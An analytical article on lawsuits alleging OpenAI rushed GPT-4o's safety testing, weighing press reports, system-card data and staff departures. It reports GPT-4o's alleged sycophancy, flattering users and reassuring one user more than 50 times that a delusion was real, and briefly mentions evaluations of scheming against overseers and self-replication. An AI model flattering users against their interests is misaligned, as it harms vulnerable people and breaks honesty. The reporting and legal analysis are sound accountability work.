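# Matthew Bergman's allegations that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's release and safety testing

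## What do Bergman's complaints allege, and what must they prove?

Matthew Bergman is an American lawyer who represents people suing technology companies over harm from their products. He founded the Social Media Victims Law Center in Seattle in 2021. On November 6, 2025, his firm and the Tech Justice Law Project, a litigation and advocacy group led by Meetali Jain, filed seven lawsuits in California against OpenAI, the developer of the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The complaints concern GPT-4o, the model that OpenAI launched in ChatGPT on May 13, 2024 and later revised several times. Bergman alleges that OpenAI cut months of safety testing (pre-release checks for harmful abilities or behaviour) to one week to launch ahead of Google. He also alleges that the model's memory and humanlike empathy made users dependent on it, and that deaths and mental breakdowns followed.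 OpenAI is fighting the cases, and no court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

Bergman's firm sues under product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products. In its cases against social media companies, the firm argues that an app's design injured its clients, regardless of what other users posted. In March 2026, the jury in the first test trial of the wider litigation over social media addiction found that Meta and Google had negligently designed Instagram and YouTube, according to the Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown*.

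The firm turned to chatbot cases in October 2024, when it and the Tech Justice Law Project sued Character.AI, a maker of chatbot companions, its two founders, and Google. In a memorandum attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), the lawyers call this the country's first wrongful-death suit against an AI company.

Four of the seven suits against OpenAI concern people who died by suicide: Amaurie Lacey, 17, of Georgia; Zane Shamblin, 23, of Texas; Joshua Enneking, 26, of Florida; and Joe Ceccanti, 48, of Oregon, whose wife, Jennifer Fox, is the plaintiff in his case. The plaintiffs in the other three suits, Jacob Irwin, Hannah Madden and Allan Brooks, survived what their lawyers call AI-related delusional disorder. According to a press release from the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), all seven users first used ChatGPT for ordinary tasks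 such as schoolwork, recipes or writing, and later came to treat it as a confidant.

### Six claims in one

The press release combines six claims, and evidence for one may not support the others. It alleges that OpenAI moved the launch forward to beat Google, cut testing to do so, had been warned by its own staff, built in features that foster dependence, and left available safeguards off, and that people came to harm as a result. Brooks's lawyers make all six claims in Tech Justice Law Project's *Brooks v. OpenAI Amended Complaint* (2025), which also carries Bergman's name.

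Bergman's complaints allege that Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google planned to present a new Gemini model on May 14, and moved GPT-4o's launch from later in the year to May 13. They cite no source for this. They also allege that OpenAI "compressed months of planned safety evaluation into just one week, according to reports", but don't identify the reports. They add, without citing a source, that safety staff demanded more time for red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and that Altman personally overruled them.

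Two quotations support the testing claim. An unnamed employee said that OpenAI had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe". Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* traces that remark to The Washington Post. OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks under a written policy called the Preparedness Framework, also admitted that the process was "squeezed". This admission is good evidence that OpenAI hurried, but it concerns catastrophic risks rather than the harms these plaintiffs allege. It does not show that anyone shortened a test for emotional reliance, meaning dependence on a chatbot for emotional support to the detriment of a user's life or relationships.

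The lawyers' second argument about testing concerns its quality more than its speed. It relies on the system card for GPT-5, a later model; a system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and known risks. From that card the lawyers infer that OpenAI had checked GPT-4o for forbidden content with single prompts, recording one answer to each harmful question. GPT-4o scored 100 percent on a category covering instructions for self-harm. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on conversations of many turns, and in August 2025 it acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can "degrade" in long exchanges. If the inference is right, OpenAI's method could have missed this problem even over many months of testing. The argument may therefore serve the lawyers better than the claim that testing took a single week, because it could hold even if that claim failed.

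The claim of internal warnings has the least support of the six. In the press release, Bergman's firm describes "internal warnings that the product was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. Brooks's lawyers refer repeatedly to "safety team warnings" but quote no pre-launch warning about sycophancy or manipulation. They cite the disputed request for more red teaming and remarks by departing staff about OpenAI's priorities in general.

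The lawyers can cite OpenAI's own statements about the features. OpenAI announced persistent memory, which carries details about a user from one conversation to the next, and the lawyers say the company switched it on by default. After an update in April 2025, OpenAI conceded that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". It has not conceded the lawyers' allegation that it chose these features to deepen dependence and lengthen sessions. The lawyers infer that purpose mostly from the way ChatGPT answered Brooks. They also mistakenly define "memory" with a quotation about models reproducing their training data, which is a different phenomenon.

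The lawyers point out that ChatGPT refuses to supply the full text of a copyrighted book, so OpenAI evidently knows how to make it decline a request. They also cite an analysis by Steven Adler, an independent investigator, who ran OpenAI's own safety classifiers over one long conversation between ChatGPT and Brooks. The classifiers flagged 83 percent of more than 200 ChatGPT messages for excessive validation and over 90 percent for affirming that the user was unique. They could perhaps have flagged the messages at the time. The lawyers allege that either the safeguards "are defective and failed" or OpenAI chose not to use them, but the press release omits the first possibility and states the second as fact.

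Brooks's complaint is most concrete in its account of his injury. Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario, asked ChatGPT to explain pi in May 2025 and came to believe he had discovered a new mathematics capable of breaking encryption. He spent over 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days. He asked more than 50 times whether any of it was real, and each time ChatGPT reassured him. An OpenAI support agent later wrote to him of "a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement". The legal paragraphs are less carefully drafted. One attributes to Brooks the loss of "her job and apartment", and the closing demand names a plaintiff called "Allan Madden", so parts of the text evidently came from Hannah Madden's suit.

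American plaintiffs often plead facts they cannot know first-hand "on information and belief", meaning that they believe them to be true based on what they have learned from others. Brooks's lawyers use the phrase for the design of ChatGPT's sign-up screen, but for the launch they either assert the facts outright or rely on unnamed reports. This is proper, since a complaint only has to state facts that would justify a verdict if true. Plaintiffs are supposed to get the proof through discovery, the compulsory exchange of documents and testimony, and OpenAI's internal test records from May 2024 are the obvious thing to look for.

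### What Raine had already alleged

Most of these allegations predate Bergman's suits. On August 26, 2025, the law firm Edelson PC and the Tech Justice Law Project sued OpenAI on behalf of the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April. They alleged that Altman had moved the launch to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible", the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. Their complaint already included the allegation that safety staff were overruled and the after-party remark. They also alleged that OpenAI could have stopped dangerous conversations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

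In Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, the parents plead everything beyond their own acts and experiences on information and belief. They allege that on May 8, 2024, five days before the launch, OpenAI replaced a rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm with an instruction to stay in the conversation. This allegation is more specific than any about the testing week, and documents could confirm or refute it fairly easily because it concerns a dated, written instruction.

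The Tech Justice Law Project helped to prepare Raine before it left that case, and some sentences in Brooks's complaint match Raine's almost word for word. The eight suits therefore repeat a single account of the launch. Bergman's suits add a wider range of people and injuries. Six of the seven users were adults, and three are alive to testify. Four of the suits also claim negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a protective statute can substitute for proof of carelessness. All four accuse OpenAI of violating California's ban on aiding suicide. Shamblin's parents also allege manslaughter, and their lawyers describe them on Tech Justice Law Project's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* page as the first plaintiffs to bring that accusation against OpenAI and Altman.

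Later complaints state the claim about testing more confidently but add little new evidence for it. The opening pages of Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), on which Bergman is co-counsel, present the single week of testing as fact, without the qualifier "according to reports". The Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) adds criticism of Altman's honesty by two former OpenAI executives, which is more relevant to his character than to what anyone tested in May 2024.

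### Where the hurry matters in law

Under California's strict product liability, a company is liable for harm caused by a defective product, without proof that the company was careless. In Brooks's complaint, lawyers at Tech Justice Law Project and Bergman's firm plead that a design is defective if it fails either of two tests. The first requires the product to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. The second requires the benefits of the design to outweigh its dangers. Both tests concern the product itself, so a jury could find GPT-4o defective or sound regardless of how long OpenAI tested it, and Brooks could win this claim without proving anything about Google or the launch date.

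Negligence depends on how OpenAI acted, so the week of testing is central here. The lawyers argue that a reasonable company would have "conducted comprehensive safety testing before going to market". They must also prove that OpenAI's failure to meet that standard was a substantial factor in the injury. For the testing claim, that probably means persuading a jury that a fuller test would have looked for emotional reliance or delusion, found it, and led OpenAI to change or withhold the model.

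The dates make it harder to blame the harms on rushed testing. Brooks says that ChatGPT served him well for nearly two years before the product changed, and his crisis began in May 2025, a year after GPT-4o's launch. His lawyers point to two events in April 2025, an expanded memory feature and the sycophantic update, neither of which could have been tested in May 2024. In their memorandum to the Superior Court of California, the plaintiffs' lawyers place the deaths and harms in all eight cases in or after April 2025. The dates are less of a problem for some plaintiffs than for others. Shamblin's parents, for example, say that his conversations grew more intense after GPT-4o's release. But for Brooks, the stronger negligence claim may concern what OpenAI did in spring 2025, when it had a year of experience with the model and no Google event to launch ahead of.

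Punitive damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the plaintiff, require still more proof. Brooks's lawyers invoke section 3294 of California's Civil Code and accuse OpenAI of "conscious disregard" for users' safety. The section requires clear and convincing evidence, and a corporation pays such damages only if an officer, director or managing agent was at fault. This is why the allegation that Altman personally overruled his safety staff matters legally. The plaintiffs need evidence of the internal warnings as well as the rush, because conscious disregard requires that the company knew of the danger, and a company could skip tests through carelessness without knowing of it.

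A failure-to-warn claim can rest on strict liability or negligence. Under strict liability, as the lawyers plead it, a manufacturer must warn of dangers that were "known or knowable" given the science of the time, so failing to look for a danger is no defence if the company could have found it. The negligence claim depends on what a prudent company would have told its users. In both claims, Brooks alleges that OpenAI gave no warning about psychological dependence and that a warning would have made him more sceptical. OpenAI could argue that he was already sceptical, since he asked ChatGPT for reassurance more than 50 times, and that a warning would have changed little. His lawyers could reply that a warning from the company would have carried more weight than his own doubts.

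Besides money, Bergman asks the court to order measures including quarterly audits by an independent monitor and yearly disclosure of OpenAI's internal safety testing.

### Product or service?

The strict liability claims depend on ChatGPT being a product. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that OpenAI has argued in court filings that it is a service. That would take it outside product liability law. The argument has some force, because strict liability grew up around manufactured goods. ChatGPT composes text in reply to a user's own words, which looks more like advice than like a car or a ladder.

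The families answer that their complaint is about design. They say OpenAI chose to favour emotional intimacy over safety and built that choice into something it distributes to everyone. Brooks's lawyers call it a "mass-market product and/or product-like software", wording that shows some caution about whether it counts as a product.

Their best precedent is their own Character.AI case. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to dismiss most of it. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in its output. Under that distinction, claims about default memory and the lack of any mechanism to end a dangerous conversation concern the product, while claims about the flattering sentences ChatGPT wrote to Brooks are more doubtful. Conway also kept Character.AI's founders in the case. The Tech Justice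 Law Project considers that decision important for later suits against company founders, and it may matter for Altman. But she ruled at a stage when judges take the alleged facts as true, and her decision does not bind a California court.

If OpenAI wins this argument, the strict liability claims fail and the negligence claims remain. The testing week would then matter much more, since the plaintiffs can prove strict liability without it. They could still win on negligence, as the jury found Meta and Google negligent in March 2026.

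### Where the cases stand

In November 2025, the seven plaintiffs asked for a single judge to manage their cases together with Raine. OpenAI supported the request. Raine's parents and First County Bank, the plaintiff in a newer suit, opposed it. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California in San Francisco granted the request for twelve cases, now known as JCCP 5431. He also paused discovery motions and challenges to the pleadings until a coordination judge took charge. Coordinated cases share preparation and get consistent rulings, but they can still go to separate trials.

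Judge Ethan Schulman now presides over JCCP 5431, which had grown to 33 cases by December 1, 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that the Tech Justice Law Project's lawyers filed four more suits in October and expected them to join the proceeding; eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately on the same day. In a parallel federal case over a murder-suicide, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the claims on April 13, 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The argument for dismissal was that the family had already sued in state court, so his ruling does not help settle whether ChatGPT is a product. No ruling on the pleadings or trial date in JCCP 5431 appears to be public as of early December 2026.

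## Was GPT-4o's safety testing cut short to launch before Google?

OpenAI hurried at least one part of GPT-4o's testing, the checks for catastrophic risks, as a member of the team that ran them admitted to a newspaper. Anonymous sources say OpenAI chose the launch date largely because of Google's developer conference, which OpenAI denies. No public evidence so far shows that Altman personally overruled his safety staff. The hurried checks don't seem to have covered the harms that Bergman's clients allege.

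### Spring 2024, by date

Outside red teamers began working on early versions of the model in early March 2024, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch* (2024) reports that OpenAI started "dry runs", apparently rehearsals of its tests, some weeks before the launch. The tests for catastrophic risks then took seven to nine days, depending on the account. If they ran until the launch, they began between May 4 and May 6.

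OpenAI launched GPT-4o with text output only on May 13, the day before Google's I/O conference. The red teamers continued testing until late June, mostly on the model's voice features, and OpenAI published the system card on August 8, almost three months after the launch.

### Where the "one week" comes from

The unnamed "reports" in Bergman's complaints are almost certainly a July 2024 Washington Post article, which contains both the "squeezed" admission and the remark about the after-party.

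According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, three people familiar with the matter told the Post that safety team members felt pressure to speed up a new testing protocol for catastrophic risks so that OpenAI could meet a May launch date set by its leadership. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." The complaints attribute the after-party remark to an OpenAI employee, but Futurism's *We basically failed at the process* describes the speaker only as an anonymous individual "familiar with the matter".

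The most useful account came from an unnamed representative of the Preparedness team, who said that the team had completed all its tests, but on a compressed schedule, and that OpenAI was "rethinking our whole way of doing it". The admission is more credible because it came from the team responsible and reflected badly on OpenAI. The Washington Examiner adds that OpenAI also told its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that reviews test results and recommends risk ratings, to expect only limited time to analyse the test results.

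Spokeswoman Lindsey Held is the only OpenAI speaker named in these accounts. She said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been "stressful for our teams". She also said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, inside and outside the company, and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. The text-only launch supports her last point.

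The complaints allege that OpenAI compressed "months of planned safety evaluation" into one week, but neither The Decoder nor the Washington Examiner reports how long the tests were supposed to take. Bergman would need the original schedule to show how large the cut was.

### Nine days, and a disputed result

The Wall Street Journal published its own account on September 27, 2024. Employees described rushed launches and inadequate safety testing, according to a summary in Slashdot's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart*. Four days later, Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) reported in Fortune's *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* that they had independently confirmed parts of the Journal's timeline. One of their sources said that teams had nine days for their safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish. Another called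 the launch "unusually chaotic even by OpenAI standards".

The nine-day and one-week figures are close enough that they probably describe the same tests. The accounts disagree about whether the tests were complete. The Preparedness representative said they were, while Kahn and colleagues report that the testing was "not entirely concluded or verified" by the launch, although the safety team had preliminarily judged GPT-4o safe to release. The team may have run every test but not finished checking the results.

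The same article contains the most serious allegation about what testers may have missed in the hurry. A source said that after the launch, a safety researcher found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, meaning how well a model can change people's opinions or get them to act. OpenAI had rated this risk "medium", and the researcher told colleagues that it might be "high". Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may not deploy a high-risk model until safeguards bring the risk down to medium, so the release broke OpenAI's own policy if the researcher was right.

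OpenAI replied that it had "followed a deliberate and empirical safety process" and that the higher ratings came from a methodological flaw in the later tests. It added that hundreds of millions of people had used the model safely. The number of users is weak evidence about persuasion, because it doesn't measure how many of them came to believe something false. The methodological explanation could well be correct, but Kahn and colleagues give no details of the flaw, so outsiders can't judge it.

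Fortune's sources all asked for anonymity because they feared breaching their confidentiality agreements. The Post, the Journal and Fortune may also have spoken to some of the same people, so their reports may not be independent. The Preparedness team's admission is stronger evidence for the basic claim that OpenAI compressed the tests.

### How months and a week can both be true

In the system card, OpenAI describes a much longer effort. More than 100 outside red teamers, who spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, tested the model in four phases between early March and late June:

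- In the first phase, ten people tried early versions in single-turn conversations, with one prompt and one answer.
- In the second, 30 people tried versions with early safeguards, in both single-turn and longer conversations.
- In the third, 65 people held longer conversations with versions closer to release.
- In the fourth, 65 people talked to near-final versions in real time through the voice mode of ChatGPT's iPhone app.

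They looked for harms including violent and sexual content, self-harm, misinformation, bias, loss of privacy, and the risks of people treating the model as human.

The Preparedness tests were separate from the red teaming. Red teamers explored the model for ways it might go wrong, while the Preparedness team measured specific dangerous abilities and compared the results with set thresholds. OpenAI says it ran these measurements throughout development, "including a final sweep before model launch". This sweep is probably what the staff had to fit into a week. A fixed launch date would shorten it more than any other testing, because it couldn't start until the model was nearly finished.

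So the months of red teaming don't refute the claim about the week, and they are a weaker answer to Bergman than they first appear. Only about ten of the roughly 16 weeks came before the launch, and OpenAI doesn't date the four phases, so it is unclear how much of the two largest was complete by May 13. The card focuses on speech, which OpenAI had not yet released. On text and images, OpenAI reports in the card only that it found no new risks beyond those it had already described for GPT-4 and its image-reading version.

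Some of the other work in the card certainly came after the text launch, including assessments by METR and Apollo Research, two independent organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities. METR found no significant increase over GPT-4 in the model's ability to act autonomously, and Apollo thought it unlikely that GPT-4o could scheme against its overseers with catastrophic results. These findings are reassuring, but they came too late to inform the decision to launch the model.

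The Preparedness results themselves cover four categories:

| Category | What OpenAI tested | Main results | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 172 hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each | Solved 19% at high-school level, 0% at college level and 1% at professional level | Low |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Whether the model helped experts and novices answer questions about creating a biological threat | Scored 69% on a related automated test of practical know-how | Low |
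| Persuasion | Whether its articles, chats and speech changed people's political opinions | Text beat professional human writers in 3 of 12 comparisons, but not overall; voice was less persuasive than people | Borderline medium for text, low for voice |
| Autonomy | Whether it could copy itself, acquire resources and do research on AI | 0% on self-replication tasks in 100 trials | Low |

OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium overall because its Preparedness Framework uses the highest rating in any category as the overall rating. Most of the category scores were far from alarming. The model failed nearly all the harder hacking exercises and every self-replication trial, so a few more weeks of testing would probably not have changed those ratings. Persuasion is the exception, because the text model had already reached medium and a later test suggested a high rating.

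### Did the hurried tests look for harm to distressed users?

Longer testing apparently would not have caught the harms the plaintiffs allege. The Post's sources were talking about tests for catastrophic harm, and none of the four categories covers flattery, emotional reliance or delusion. With two months instead of a week, the Preparedness team would probably have run the same tests more carefully. This is a serious problem for the negligence claims, because the plaintiffs must connect the missing tests to their injuries.

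Persuasion comes closest to those injuries, since Allan Brooks says ChatGPT persuaded him that he had discovered a new mathematics. But OpenAI measured whether people changed their minds about political topics after reading an article or talking to the model. Its study of the voice model surveyed more than 3,800 people and checked their opinions again a week later. A model could change few opinions on such a test and still lead a user into a delusion over 300 hours of private conversation. It could also change many opinions without causing delusions, so even a "high" rating would not show that OpenAI had overlooked the danger to Brooks.

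OpenAI did test for self-harm, outside the Preparedness programme. GPT-4o got perfect scores for withholding self-harm instructions in both text and speech. But the scores in the system card are for the text model in use in August and a newer voice model, so they don't measure how the May version performed before launch.

The Raine family's lawyers, like Brooks's, infer that OpenAI tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts. In Edelson, Wade-Scott, Scharg and colleagues' *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), they add that the model's score for self-harm instructions fell to 73.5 percent when OpenAI later tested it in conversations of several turns. The system card contradicts part of the inference, because red teamers held longer conversations from the second phase onwards. The inference may still be right about the scored tests. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the red teamers' conversations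 were about self-harm, how long they lasted, or what the red teamers found.

The hurry could still have contributed to the harm. If OpenAI had launched in July, the red teamers, who were looking at self-harm and at people's tendency to treat the model as human, would have finished first. But a delay alone might have changed little. OpenAI had the red teamers' findings by August, when it noted early signs of attachment among testers and promised further study, and it kept GPT-4o on the market.

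The other argument concerns the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. Edelson and colleagues allege that the rushed schedule left OpenAI no time to remove contradictions from it. By their account, ChatGPT had to refuse requests for help with self-harm, but also had to "assume best intentions" and could not ask users what they meant. This would connect the schedule directly to how ChatGPT treated suicidal users, which the Preparedness tests don't. But the lawyers cite no source for the claim that haste caused the contradiction, and rules written without time pressure can be contradictory too. Drafts of the Model Spec from spring 2024 would be better evidence.

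### The mental health tests OpenAI says it ran

OpenAI filed its answer to the Raine suit on November 25, 2025. It denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam Raine's death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI has also argued that GPT-4o went through extensive mental health evaluations before its launch, Times of AI reported.

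If OpenAI can document those evaluations, they would be its best response to the testing claim, far more relevant than anything about hacking or biological weapons. It does not appear to have published them. *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI's public statement on the day of the filing, described the company's current safeguards but did not mention any mental health tests of GPT-4o before release. The system card has no mental health score apart from the self-harm results. The family's lawyer complained that OpenAI's answer did not address the rushed launch, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*.

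OpenAI's later safety reports suggest that any such tests were limited. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 launched more than a year after GPT-4o, yet OpenAI noted that its tests for mental health and emotional reliance had not been available at that launch. It ran them afterwards, when it compared that version with the October 2025 one. The August version did badly, scoring 0.273 for mental health and 0.507 for emotional reliance, where 1 is perfect. The October version scored 0.926 and 0.976. OpenAI cautions that the error rates do not represent average use.

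According to OpenAI, tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm came later still, ahead of GPT-5.3 Instant. The company therefore cannot have used either set on GPT-4o in May 2024.

Some of GPT-4o's red teamers specialised in psychology, healthcare or child safety, and OpenAI may count their work, along with the self-harm tests, as mental health evaluation. If so, its statement in court would be true but much less impressive. This would also fit the lawyers' theory that OpenAI tested for the wrong things.

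### Google's date, and who refused more time

OpenAI could have rushed the tests for reasons unrelated to Google. The evidence that Google was the reason comes mainly from Kahn and colleagues. Their sources said that OpenAI knew Google would present new AI features at its May 14 conference and preview a model with abilities similar to GPT-4o's. They write that OpenAI "desperately wanted to steal attention" from those announcements and scheduled its own event for the day before. OpenAI says that only its internal safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model.

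The sources' account is more plausible than OpenAI's. The one-day gap between the rival launches could be a coincidence, but people with knowledge of the company say it wasn't, and OpenAI denied this without explaining why the safety staff had so little time. Still, no internal message or sworn statement confirming the motive seems to be public. Bergman's complaints also allege that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-4o later in the year, which Kahn and colleagues don't report.

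The allegation that Altman himself overruled the safety staff is unsourced and much less well supported. In Brooks's amended complaint, Tech Justice Law Project (2025) accuses Altman of "deliberately bypassing critical safety protocols". News stories repeat the allegation, but IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, for example, attributes it to the lawsuits, so the article adds no independent support.

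Fortune's source said it was Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, who turned the safety teams down. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, but when they pleaded for more time on this one, she said the date could not change. Someone above her may have set the date, and Altman was chief executive, but the source did not say so. Kahn and colleagues do report that Altman pushed to release a different model, o1, which many staff thought was not ready. OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024.

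"Bypassing" is probably also too strong a word, because the Preparedness team did test GPT-4o and the Safety Advisory Group did recommend a rating, even if both had to work too fast.

In a video deposition presented in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Murati said under oath that Altman had once told her, wrongly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether she thought he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. This is damaging to Altman and makes the allegation about GPT-4o somewhat easier to believe. But Harrison Dupré does not identify the model, so the testimony is not evidence about the May 2024 launch. Bergman's side would do well to ask Murati who chose May 13, and whether Altman knew that the safety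 teams had asked for more time.

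## Do the departures of safety staff and wider criticism of AI labs support the claim?

The resignations show that senior safety researchers distrusted OpenAI's priorities in 2024. But the resignations are poor evidence about GPT-4o's testing, because none of the researchers below appears to have publicly given the testing as a reason for leaving.

In its press release, the Social Media Victims Law Center describes the shortened testing and then alleges that "top safety researchers resigned in protest". It doesn't name them, but it probably means Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led a research team with him, since both left within days of the launch. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, and in a footnote to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state's lawyers write that "this rushed review" led both men to leave. They cite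 no source for this, although most of the complaint's more than 120 footnotes are citations.

### What Sutskever and Leike said

Sutskever announced his departure on May 14, 2024, the day after the launch. In a warm post on X, he said he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial" under Altman and other leaders he named. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He said he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally, and he did not mention GPT-4o's tests, its memory or its users' mental health.

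Sutskever's farewell was polite, but he may have had objections that he kept to himself. OpenAI was asking departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, as Vox reported the week he left, and it dropped the practice soon afterwards. In 2023 he had sent OpenAI's board memos accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", including about internal safety protocols, as the Florida Attorney General recounts. The board fired Altman that November and reinstated him within days. Since this quarrel began at least six months before GPT-4o's launch, the launch is unlikely to be the main reason Sutskever left.

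Leike did protest, writing on X on May 17 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time, until we finally reached a ..." (Silicon UK, *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns*). The Decoder reported that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and sometimes had to fight for computing power.

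Leike didn't mention GPT-4o, memory or mental health either. He wanted OpenAI to put more effort into preparing for the next generation of models, including work on security, monitoring and effects on society. He dated the problem to "the past years", so a single week of testing can't have been his whole complaint. GPT-4o had launched four days earlier, though, and was plausibly one of the "shiny products" he had in mind.

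Leike had already made the same criticism privately in an email to the board, writing that OpenAI was "prioritizing the product and revenue above all else", with safety third. The Florida Attorney General quotes the email from a New Yorker article of April 2026. It is good evidence of how OpenAI's head of alignment saw the company. It could help Bergman show that commercial pressure was a plausible motive for the hurry, but Leike doesn't say in it which tests suffered.

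OpenAI defended its safety practices. Altman thanked Leike and agreed that the company had "a lot more to do". The next day, in a joint statement, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that it would be fine if meeting their safety standards delayed future releases. That is hard to reconcile with accounts of GPT-4o's launch five days earlier, when the release date apparently stayed fixed and safety staff had to work around it.

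### A team for a different problem

Sutskever and Leike ran OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which the company set up in July 2023. The team's job was to work out how to ensure that AI systems far more capable than humans would do what people intend, before anyone built one. According to Lawfare, OpenAI publicly promised the team 20 percent of the company's computing resources and dissolved it almost as soon as its two leaders left. The Florida Attorney General, again relying on the New Yorker, alleges that the team actually got 1 or 2 percent, mostly on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

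If that is accurate, OpenAI broke a specific promise about safety, and a jury might trust its other assurances less. But the superalignment team did not decide whether a new version of ChatGPT was ready. The Preparedness team ran the tests that staff called rushed, and OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team only after GPT-4o had launched, so the closure can't have shortened those tests.

A weaker connection is that Leike was head of alignment as well as co-leader of the superalignment team, and a chatbot that flatters someone into a delusion is misaligned in an everyday way. With more computing power, his researchers might have developed methods that made ChatGPT less flattering. Bergman would have to show that such methods would have been ready by May 2024, or at least before his clients came to harm in 2025.

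### Others who left

Two of the best-known critics resigned before the launch. William Saunders, a member of the superalignment team whom Florida's lawyers quote, left in February 2024. He said that OpenAI prioritised "getting out newer, shinier products". Fortune (2024) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the governance of advanced AI, quit in April after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. Because the tests ran in May, they cannot have been the reason either man resigned.

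Others left later, and Fortune names eight researchers who had gone by late August, including John Schulman, another co-founder. Schulman moved to Anthropic, a rival, to focus on alignment, and said publicly that a lack of support for that work at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. Steven Adler, who analysed Brooks's conversations, is also a former OpenAI safety researcher. He left in late 2024. His analysis is useful to Brooks because it draws on the chat logs, regardless of Adler's opinion of OpenAI.

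It is therefore fair to say that Leike "resigned in protest", and arguably that Kokotajlo did too. But the claim that several top researchers resigned in protest over GPT-4o's testing goes well beyond what any of them said.

### Was GPT-4o part of a pattern?

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Saunders and Kokotajlo, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and asked for anonymous ways to report dangers and an end to agreements that forbid criticism. They listed risks ranging from manipulation and misinformation to human extinction. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was important. The letter helps explain why the people who described GPT-4o's launch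 to reporters would not give their names, but it does not discuss that launch or any other.

Five US senators, led by Brian Schatz, wrote to Altman on July 22, ten days after The Washington Post reported the rushed tests. They asked about OpenAI's safety practices and its treatment of critics, whether it would keep the 20 percent promise, and whether the government could test its next major model before release. Altman replied on X that OpenAI would devote at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety "across the entire company", a looser commitment than giving that share to one team. He also said OpenAI was arranging early access for the government's AI Safety Institute, but he did not say how long OpenAI had tested GPT-4o.

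The best evidence of a pattern is a Financial Times report from April 2025. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had only days to check new models for serious risks, compared with months in the past. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which came out in 2023. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had thoroughly tested its models for catastrophic risks.

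The six months are also a rough benchmark for Bergman's allegation that OpenAI squeezed "months" of testing into a week. But OpenAI could have planned a much shorter schedule for GPT-4o, which it considered similar to GPT-4 in many respects, and automated tests can take less time without being worse. Like the Post's sources, the testers were talking mainly about catastrophic risks rather than emotional reliance.

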